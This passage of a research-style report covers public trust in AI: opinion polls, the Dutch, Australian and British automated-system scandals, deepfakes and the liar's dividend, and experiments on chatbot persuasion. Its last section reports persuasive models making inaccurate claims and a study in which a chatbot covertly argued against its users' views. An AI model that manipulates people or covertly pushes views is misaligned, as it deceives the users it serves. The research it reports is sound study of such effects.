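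The Quinnipiac result is more informative because its two polls came before and after both events. The share expecting more harm than good from AI was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. The best evidence that trust declined is that the share calling AI harmful to humanity rose from 47% in August to 52% in December. This small change is probably real. Newpost.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that 13% of people in the December poll saw a positive effect on society, up from 11% in September.

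Distrust of the companies is stronger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In Britain, three in five people were not fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). There are no earlier figures to compare these with, so they do not show whether the events of the summer made any difference.

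YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing concern in the week of the September warnings. But in a YouGov survey from December 2025, 75% of Britons were already worried that AI could threaten humanity, so a new incident cannot raise that number very much.

### Why the timing does not show the cause

Opinion of AI was getting worse well before July. By March, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good had risen 11 points in a year, more than any change in the table. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that in August half of respondents were worried about AI and 30% were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024. In Britain, King's College London found that the share seeing more risks than benefits rose slowly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. A further decline in opinion after July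 might only continue these trends.

People had other reasons to turn against AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The Pew Research Center reported in December that views had become more negative during the year. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) identifies worry about AI moving too fast as one part of the change, but young adults were also increasingly concerned about education and the environment. Data centers had also become an issue in the midterm elections. Lenta.ru links the December rise to recent failures in important transport and banking systems, so even that change may have had little to do with the July breach.

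YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, and 61% are now. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI failures, so the difference must come from something else, such as which news they followed or which politicians they associate with AI.

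The September polls also cannot separate the effect of the breach from the effect of the warnings. A person who became more worried that month may have been reacting to what the agents did or to a scientist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Only the first reaction would be an effect of an AI failure. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves, the kind of danger the breach illustrated, while 52% chose humans using AI to do harm.

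The breach may have affected trust in AI even though the polls stayed flat. Good news about AI could have offset the bad, and people who already distrusted it could have lost more trust without changing their answer.

Most importantly, these questions are about AI, or the AI companies, as a whole. To detect spillover, pollsters would have to ask separately about OpenAI and its rivals, before and after the breach, and see whether trust in the rivals fell too. They could also show an account of the breach to a random half of respondents and compare the two halves' answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished a survey of 1,320 American adults on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Asking the same people the same questions again would give much better evidence than comparing different polls.

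### Distrust alongside growing use

People who distrust AI often use it anyway. In the March Quinnipiac poll, TechSpot reported, 27% of Americans said they never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who trusted AI hardly ever or only sometimes stayed at around three-quarters. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half of the population used AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. Regular use does not seem to remove the worry. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, almost the same as the share of Americans in general.

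O'Neill's question, "To do what?", explains much of the apparent contradiction between these answers. Someone can trust a chatbot to draft a letter that they will read before sending, but refuse to let it spend their money. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 72% of Britons said they would not trust AI to act for them without approval. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans to imagine an AI tool that was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted both the tool and a human. People seem to accept AI much more readily when somebody can overrule it, which fits the experiment in which human oversight removed the spillover.

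Use is also a poor measure of trust when people have little choice. A King's College London survey found that 70% of British adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. Some of them presumably use it because their employer expects them to or a company has built it into a product they already had. The same survey found that 42% deliberately limit their use of AI, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security. Distrust can therefore change people's behavior even while the number of users grows.

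A poll showing distrust of AI does not mean that people are about to abandon it, since use can rise even when trust is low. Distrust is likely to have the most effect where people can easily avoid AI, or where using it would mean giving up control.

### Whether AI could have a Hindenburg

Perhaps the incidents of 2026 were too small and technical to change many minds, and a spectacular disaster would do far more. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford University, takes this possibility seriously. Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, quotes him as saying that after the Hindenburg disaster the airship was "a dead technology from that point on". His examples of a similar disaster for AI include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that brings down a major company. He blames the risk on heavy commercial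 pressure to release a promising technology before anyone has tested it properly.

The fire that destroyed the *Hindenburg* in 1937 killed 36 people and ended passenger travel by airship. Deadlier accidents had not ended it, including the crashes of the British airship R101, which killed 48 people in 1930, and the American *Akron*, which killed 73 in 1933. The dramatic film of the *Hindenburg* probably made a difference. So did competition from airplanes, which were improving quickly, began regular passenger flights across the Atlantic two years later, and were about to displace airships anyway.

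The history of nuclear power supports Wooldridge better. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990, although none were of the Soviet design that failed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany soon shut eight reactors, and it closed its last three in 2023. In both countries, a distant accident at one kind of plant helped end the use of different kinds. But France kept its reactors, China built dozens more, and nuclear power still supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. Accidents also only partly explain its decline. In the United States, utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly.

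In aviation, distrust has usually been limited to the aircraft that failed. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and regulators grounded that model around the world. Other aircraft kept flying, and the MAX returned to service in the United States after about 20 months. Investigators had traced the crashes to one flight-control system, which gave passengers a reason to see other planes as different. This resembles the experiment in which spillover disappeared once people learned that the algorithms had little in common. Travelers also had a practical reason to keep flying, since they had no other quick way to cross an ocean.

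Self-driving cars have already provided a small test of Wooldridge's idea. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo, a rival, kept expanding, so the failure ended one company's business but not the technology. An accident that killed hundreds of people might have had a different result.

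AI is in a stronger position than the airship was, because it has many uses and most of them have no obvious alternative to it. A single disaster is therefore unlikely to end confidence in all AI. But aviation was protected by the fact that passengers can find out which aircraft they are boarding, whereas people often do not know which model runs the product they are using. If a fault in one widely used model killed many people, other companies would struggle to convince the public that their products were safe, and some of those products would in fact be unsafe. Some governments might then ban certain uses of AI for decades, much as Italy closed its reactors, while other countries carried on.

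## When public bodies rely on faulty automated systems

People who distrust the tax office still have to deal with it. A faulty automated system in a public agency can therefore go on harming people long after they notice something is wrong. It can also damage trust in public institutions, because people hold the agency responsible for its system.

The worst cases follow much the same pattern. An agency automates a judgment that officials used to make case by case, so a single mistake affects thousands of people at once. Staff assume that the output is right. Appeals fail because whoever hears them relies on the same output or the same reading of the law. Officials who learn of the fault deny it, sometimes for years. The public eventually learns both that the system was wrong and that people in authority had kept this quiet.

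The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon system all followed this pattern. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, which played only a small part in it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the tax authorities, who ran the scheme, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. They could demand all the money back because a signature was missing or a parent had paid their own share late.

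Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the risk classification model that the authorities adopted in 2013. The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. It was self-learning, meaning that it could change how it scored people without a programmer's instructions. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it got higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them.

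An official who received a high-risk file could not see what had produced the score, so had little basis for disagreeing with it. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to claim money back whether or not there had been fraud. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, a parliamentary inquiry found that the highest Dutch administrative court had kept approving the "all or nothing approach" even when its disastrous consequences were known. The court apologized in 2021. The inquiry also blamed the cabinet, parliament and the press, which had encouraged one another to be tough on fraud, and warned that it could happen again.

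Officials made matters worse by concealing what they knew. The political scientist Otjes writes in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that the government was very slow to give journalists and parliament information, and blacked out whole pages when it did. In December 2020 an earlier parliamentary committee concluded that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law and had given parliament incomplete and incorrect information. The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021.

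At that point the government expected to compensate about 9,000 families. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to questions from the lower house, reports 43,753 recognized victims by the end of 2025. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including just over €1.7 billion in compensation under the two main schemes. Victims received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment.

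The operation has repeated some of the original faults. A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognized as victims, about a third of the total. Courts set the agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them. By July 2026, parliament was also asking about press reports that some people might have received too much, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

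Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, but the scandal may not have caused most of these removals. When Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it did not find that being a victim had made child-protection measures more likely. Many of the families were already in difficulty before the tax authorities accused them.

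The algorithm probably deserves less blame than it usually gets. The wrongful demands began years before 2013, and Amnesty International itself describes the model as a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The model helped choose whom to investigate, but under the policy, a family could lose everything over a small mistake. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer without changing what happened to the parents it selected. A more accurate model might even have found more small mistakes.

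### Robodebt and Horizon

Robodebt, which Australia's welfare authorities ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on simple division. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The computer would attribute A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money.

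She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. Staff had investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. Under Robodebt the number rose to about 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled against the practice in several cases. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people in the same position did not hear about his rulings. The government conceded only in November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. The royal commission on the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

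Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, was ordinary software too. Its bugs could make a branch appear short of cash. The Post Office demanded the missing money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and many paid from their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

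English courts presume that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Post Office had such evidence and failed to disclose it to defendants. It also told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble. In 2019 a High Court judge compared its faith in Horizon to a belief that the earth is flat. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in 2025 that some senior staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce false figures. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

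| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Self-learning risk model from 2013, combined with harsh rules | Fixed arithmetic | Accounting software with bugs |
| Main period of harm | Mid-2000s to 2019 | 2015 to 2019 | 1999 to 2015 |
| People affected | 43,753 recognized victims by the end of 2025 | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | More than 900 convicted; about 10,000 eligible for redress |
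| Money | About €6.9 billion spent on the recovery operation by the end of 2025 | A$1.76 billion demanded and about A$751 million collected | More than £1 billion paid in redress by mid-2025 |
| Official finding | The government violated basic principles of the rule of law | The scheme was neither fair nor legal | Some senior staff knew or should have known of the errors |

Australia has repaid the money it collected. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a first settlement and, in 2025, a further A$475 million.

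Robodebt and Horizon are evidence about automation in general, not about AI. They are still relevant to AI because people deferred to the software, appeals failed and officials denied the faults for reasons that did not depend on how the software worked. A modern model could make some of these problems worse. An expert could explain Robodebt's flaw to a judge in a few minutes, but nobody could have done that for a self-learning model whose users could not see the reasons for its scores.

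### What happened to trust in the Netherlands

In the last quarter of 2022, only 25% of Dutch people had confidence in the lower house of parliament, the lowest level since the survey began in 2012. The quarterly figures make the childcare benefits scandal a much less convincing explanation for this low than is suggested by the opening photograph in Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*, which shows people protesting about the scandal.

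Confidence in the lower house was 44% just before the pandemic. It rose to 58% in the spring of 2020, as people rallied behind their leaders, and was still 58% at the end of that year, when the parliamentary committee published its damning report. It slipped to 53% in the first quarter of 2021, when the cabinet resigned, then fell to 41% in the next quarter, only 3 points below its pre-pandemic level. It fell another 16 points by the end of 2022, long after the scandal had become public.

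The pandemic makes these numbers hard to interpret. Snel, Engbersen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 50,473 people for *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, a little under half of them more than once. Trust in the national government fell from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021, and the fall was closely related to growing discontent with pandemic policy. It was about equally steep among people with and without a migration background. If the scandal had been the main cause, one might expect a steeper fall among people with a migration background, since the tax authorities had singled out applicants without Dutch nationality. But this is weak evidence against the scandal's importance, because at most 3.5% of respondents in any round had a non-Western background.

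The prime minister, Mark Rutte, also kept much of his personal support. In January 2021 Otjes observed that the scandal did not seem to have hurt Rutte or his party in the polls, partly because many voters thought he had handled the pandemic well. His party again won the most seats in the March election.

Later events suggest that dishonesty may have damaged trust more than the original error did. Later that month, a photographer captured a negotiator's notes that mentioned a "position elsewhere" for Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had helped to expose the scandal. Rutte denied discussing Omtzigt. Official records then showed that he had, and Rutte said he had misremembered. Confidence in parliament dropped by 12 points in the following quarter. But people were also tired of lockdowns and the country still had no new government, so the timing doesn't prove that the denial caused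 the drop.

*Vertrouwen in de politiek*, a 2025 briefing to parliament by van der Meer and den Ridder, reviews the research on political trust. It attributes low trust since 2021 to a combination of causes, including the benefits scandal, a scandal over earthquakes caused by gas extraction, the failure to solve problems such as housing, and constant political quarrels. It calls this a crisis of trustworthiness, meaning that people trusted politicians less because politicians had performed badly. On O'Neill's view of trust, at least part of the fall was therefore a sensible response.

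### Whether the damage spread

Surveys suggest that the scandal did not permanently damage trust, even in the agency that caused it, where the effect should be clearest. Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025) reports the marks out of ten that benefit recipients have given the benefits agency. Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025) reports the marks that private taxpayers have given the tax administration, which included the benefits agency during the scandal. The percentages in the table come from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*.

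| Rated by the Dutch public | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency (mark out of 10) | 6.64 | 6.03 | 6.27 | 6.05 | 6.93 |
| Tax administration (mark out of 10) | 6.60 | 6.08 | 6.12 | 5.92 | 6.44 |
| Trust in civil servants | 46.3% | 46.2% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| Trust in the lower house | 40.0% | 42.4% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 24.6% |

The agency's rating fell by about 0.6 points as the scandal unfolded but had reached a record high by 2025, while parliament's has sunk to a new low. Since the public has largely forgiven the agency, later governments and their quarrels are a more likely explanation for parliament's decline than the scandal. For example, Ipsos I&O's *Prinsjesdagonderzoek NOS 2025* (2025) found that trust in national politics rose to 44% after a new cabinet took office in 2024, then fell.

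The agency's recovery may be less impressive than it looks. Dienst Toeslagen commissioned the survey itself, and both the panel and the wording of the question changed over time. Service ratings can also rise while trust falls. Between 2024 and 2025, private taxpayers rated the tax administration's service higher, but their trust in it fell from 3.2 to 3.0 out of 5, and new wording explains only part of that fall. Most importantly, the survey covers benefit recipients in general, few of whom were victims, and the victims' trust may not have recovered at all.

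Trust in the courts, police and health care hardly fell. In 2021, trust in judges, the police and the armed forces rose or held steady while trust in the lower house fell, according to NL Times' *Confidence in Dutch parliament fell sharply during second Covid year* (2022). In 2022, almost 80% of people trusted the judiciary, the police and health care. A year later, 77.5% trusted judges, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. Yet the courts had badly failed the parents in the scandal, so trust did not closely follow responsibility. The public seems to have blamed politicians and the tax authorities, whose part was easier to see.

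The damage therefore seems to have spread from the benefits agency to the rest of the tax administration, and it probably contributed to the decline of trust in national politics, but it did not become a general loss of faith in Dutch institutions. This spread was narrower than the spillover from one AI system to others in the experiments with benefit algorithms.

### Australia and Britain

Survey data show no clear effect of Robodebt on Australians' trust in government. In the Australian Election Study, which surveys voters after each national election, 26% said people in government could be trusted in 2016, just as the scheme was expanding. The figure was 25% in 2019, a record low, and 30% in 2022, after the government had admitted that the debts were unlawful. The pandemic and a change of government may have hidden some damage. But if Robodebt had strongly affected trust in government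 as a whole, the figure would probably not have risen after the scheme collapsed.

In Britain, the timing makes it hard to attribute record distrust of government to the Post Office Horizon scandal. The *British Social Attitudes* survey found in 2023 that a record 45% of people almost never trusted governments to put the nation's needs above their party's interests. Many people had only vaguely heard of Horizon until January 2024, when a television drama caused national outrage about it. By then, Brexit, officials' lockdown parties and the rising cost of living had already given people plenty of reasons to distrust the government.

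The evidence about victims' health is better than the evidence about their trust. In 2023 Bethany Growns and colleagues published a survey of 101 people whom the Post Office had wrongly accused, many of whom had also been convicted. About two-thirds had serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though people who volunteer for such a survey may be worse affected than other victims. National averages of trust would not reveal even a total loss of trust among victims, because victims are such a small share of the population (about a quarter of a percent for the 43,753 recognized Dutch victims, for instance).

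### What survey experiments add

Experiments avoid the problem of the pandemic, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. In some versions, people did the work. In others, AI did it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The remaining versions described the same benefits but added one of three risks of delegating work to AI: the government could become unable to manage without it, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

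Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made people feel more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions. When the description mentioned any of the three risks, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

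Wuttke and colleagues warn of a "failure-by-success" dynamic, in which early gains win support for AI and trust falls later, once people understand what they have given up. The experiment shows that people can give the risks more weight than the benefits, at least for a few minutes. It does not show that this happens over years of using a real service, and the descriptions contained no actual failure.

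Only the AI versions came with a warning about appeals or secrecy, so nobody read about human officials whose decisions could not be challenged, although that is roughly what Dutch parents faced. Respondents may have been objecting mainly to the lack of an appeal, and might have disliked it just as much without AI.

### Error, automation or denial

The errors caused the initial harm, and automation greatly increased the number of people affected. Robodebt is the clearest example. A clerk who divided a yearly income by 26 made the same mistake, but could not make it 20,000 times a week. Automation also made the errors harder to challenge, because staff and judges tended to believe a computer over the person in front of them.

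Denial probably caused most of the damage to trust. It let the harm continue for years after people began reporting it, and it turned a mistake into something officials had chosen to do. Van der Meer and den Ridder identify fair and impartial treatment by the state as by far the most important explanation for political trust among those that concern government's own conduct. Prosecuting a sub-postmaster while withholding evidence of a bug is certainly unfair in that sense, though the bug itself is not.

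England's 2020 exam results are a useful comparison. The pandemic had canceled exams, so the regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and it lowered almost 40% of them. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm within four days. The episode was humiliating and the head of the regulator resigned, but there was no long cover-up. The comparison is imperfect because restoring a grade is much easier than restoring a lost home or business. The students also all received their results on the same morning and could see that others were affected, whereas each sub-postmaster had reason to think the fault was their own.

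If denial matters this much, more accurate software will not be enough to protect trust. Agencies also need to let people see why a system singled them out, and someone outside the agency must be able to overrule it. The Post Office could have found out what was wrong with Horizon, but an agency that uses a self-learning system may not know why the system chose a particular family. That family would find it hard to tell whether officials were unable to explain the decision or were refusing to.

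## How fake media and AI persuasion affect trust in evidence

When officials deny a fault, other people need records to prove them wrong. In the Netherlands in 2021, a photograph of a negotiator's notes helped expose an untrue denial by Mark Rutte. Software can now produce a convincing photograph of notes that nobody wrote. As a result, people may believe fakes or stop believing true records, and public figures may exploit that doubt by calling a true record fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

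People who know that convincing fakes exist can doubt a true record, even if they have never seen a fake. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* sets out Chesney and Citron's reasoning that as the public learns how realistic deepfakes (AI-made images, recordings and videos of things that never happened) have become, it gets easier to believe a false claim that something real is a deepfake. Even a well-meant warning about deepfakes can therefore help a liar. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

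### What a careful viewer should believe

Suppose a video shows a politician taking a bribe, and a viewer cannot tell by looking whether it is real. She has to judge by how common fakes are among videos of this kind. If 2% are fake, she should be 98% confident that this one is genuine, but if 30% are fake, only 70% confident.

Suppose a politician claims that a genuine video is a deepfake, and that politicians deny every fake and half of the genuine videos. If 20 of 1,000 videos are fake, politicians would deny those 20 and 490 genuine ones, so 96% of the videos they deny would be real. If 300 are fake, they would deny those 300 and 350 genuine ones, so only 54% of the videos they deny would be real. The same lie would lower a reasonable person's confidence that the video is real by 2 points in the first case, from 98% to 96%, and by 16 points in the second, from 70% to 54%.

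A newspaper that investigates such videos might vouch for 90% of the genuine ones and 5% of the fakes. Out of 1,000 videos with 300 fakes, it would vouch for 630 genuine videos and 15 fakes, so the viewer could be almost 98% confident that a video it backs is genuine. All these numbers are invented, and the last row of the table assumes that the newspaper's checks do not depend on what the politician says.

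| What the viewer knows | Confidence if 2% are fake | Confidence if 30% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common fakes are | 98% | 70% |
| The politician denies it | 96.1% | 53.8% |
| The newspaper vouches for it | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| The politician denies it and the newspaper vouches for it | 99.8% | 95.5% |

The newspaper's backing adds about 2 points to the viewer's confidence in a video when fakes are rare and almost 28 when they are common, even though the viewer is slightly less sure of the backed videos when fakes are common. A rise in fakes can therefore make a good newspaper more useful while lowering trust in it.

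A viewer's trust in a video depends on the share of videos she believes are fake. If the true share is 2% but alarming articles have convinced her it is 30%, she will doubt genuine videos as much as if 30% really were fake. Similarly, a newspaper that checks its videos can reduce her doubt only if she knows that it checks them.

### When people do see a fake

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially hurt a politician's reputation and changed how people intended to vote. Text-only fakes did not have these effects. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as AI-made ones, which suggests that AI mainly makes fakes cheaper and easier to produce.

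Journalists' fact checks reduced the harm in Dan's experiment. But in a later study, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that support for the targeted politicians fell even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and that standard fact checks did not undo all of the damage. Teaching people to spot fakes would therefore not fully protect the people shown in them.

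Outside the laboratory, people often judge a recording without examining it. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted audio in which Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, supposedly discussed an attack on civilians. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzes the comments under the post, only 10.3% of which mentioned AI. Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because it clashed with their politics, which would have led them to reject a genuine recording too. Some believed the recording and explained away what al-Burhan seemed to say.

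Harmful deepfakes may reach few people. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran an automatic detector over 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It flagged 5.9% of the election-related images as deepfakes, but most of these were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. The harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Detectors make mistakes, however, and a single fake at the right moment could still matter. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, in *Beyond Credibility*, point out that other kinds of misleading video, such as real footage with a false caption, are more common than deepfakes.

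### Politicians who call true reports fake

The best evidence on the liar's dividend comes from five experiments that Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, all out of office by then, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement in which he called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and the other blamed his political opponents.

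When the scandal was reported in text, both versions of the politician's claim that the story was fake raised support for him. Across the studies, appealing to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support him, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw him call the story fake. Even people from the other party became more supportive of him.

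Video was much harder to deny. The appeal to uncertainty had no effect in either video study. Blaming opponents did not raise support in February 2021 but raised it by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%, so the lie may have become more believable. The second study also came just after an election, when people may have been more willing to side with their party, and it used a different pool of participants.

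These results are only partly evidence about AI, because falsely calling a story fake worked best against written reports, which anyone could always have made up. In 2017, when hardly anyone was talking about deepfakes, an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his own remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. In one of the experiments, calling a story fake worked better than apologizing (by 0.10 standard deviations) but not significantly better than a plain denial. Some or all of the liar's dividend may therefore be the benefit people have long gained from refusing to admit anything.

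In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the leadership of politicians who lied at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 for those who apologized. The lie also made participants more inclined to think that the video was manipulated.

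These effects are large, but comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look more effective. A politician who apologizes has admitted to being drunk at work, and no participants saw a politician who stayed silent, so the apology may have hurt ratings more than the lie helped them. Belief that someone had tampered with the video explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lying can work better than confessing, but weaker evidence that people no longer believe what they see.

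In both sets of experiments, the researchers also asked whether people trusted the media, and found that calling a story fake made no difference to that trust compared with staying silent. Schiff and colleagues found that trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower when the politician called the story fake than when he apologized, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Grohmann and colleagues found no such difference. A single lie seems to help the politician who tells it without much effect on trust in the media. However, people who worry about the liar's dividend are concerned about many politicians telling the same lie over several years, which these studies did not test.

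### The readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*

Doubt about true records is easier to study when no politician is involved. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports that people who were given information about generative AI to help them tell true news from false found news less believable. A German newspaper made it possible to observe what readers do once they doubt the news.

In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, one of Germany's most respected newspapers, to give 17,199 of its readers one of two quizzes (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The other had to say in which countries real news pictures had been taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz and 88% on the quiz about countries.

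Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in six news outlets and social media platforms fell by 0.05 standard deviations on average. An earlier summary by Campante and colleagues (2025) put the fall at 0.1, which is still small. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell, but only from about 2.91 to 2.89 out of 3.

The same readers then used the newspaper more. Among about 6,000 participants whose browsing the researchers could follow, those who had taken the AI quiz visited 2.5% more often over the next three days. The extra visits soon faded, but five months later the share who still subscribed was about 1 percentage point higher, so roughly a third fewer had canceled. Campante and colleagues give much the same explanation as in the table above: AI makes every source less certain, but it does less damage to a newspaper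 that checks its pictures, which becomes more valuable by comparison.

This result is the best evidence that distrust can push people towards reliable sources, because the study measured what people did. But the participants were an unusual group. About 94% already subscribed to the newspaper, and they trusted it almost as much as the scale allowed. The extra visits came from its heaviest readers, while light readers did not visit more. In a survey of a different sample in February 2026, the researchers found no effect on concern or on trust in any outlet.

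People who are already suspicious of the mainstream press may turn to alternative news channels instead, as skeptical people did in earlier research described in *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025). When they want to know whether a video is real, they then rely on a source that may vouch for it even if it is fake.

### Chatbots that argue

AI can also mislead people by talking to them, without a fake recording. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a model that tried to change their minds. They tested 19 models and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

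A typical conversation with an AI model moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. It was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and in the study that checked, over a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than 1 point. Models that researchers told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

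The more persuasive models were also less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 16 points. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation had about one inaccurate claim.

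The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that gives many facts seems to run out of accurate ones. This is still a problem for listeners, because a long list of specific facts is normally a sign that the speaker knows the subject.

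Persuasion was weaker in a real election. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarizes a *Nature* study in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 vote. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and notes that political advertising usually shifts the vote by less than one percentage point. In the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the opponent, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

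In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss politics with a machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that agreement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

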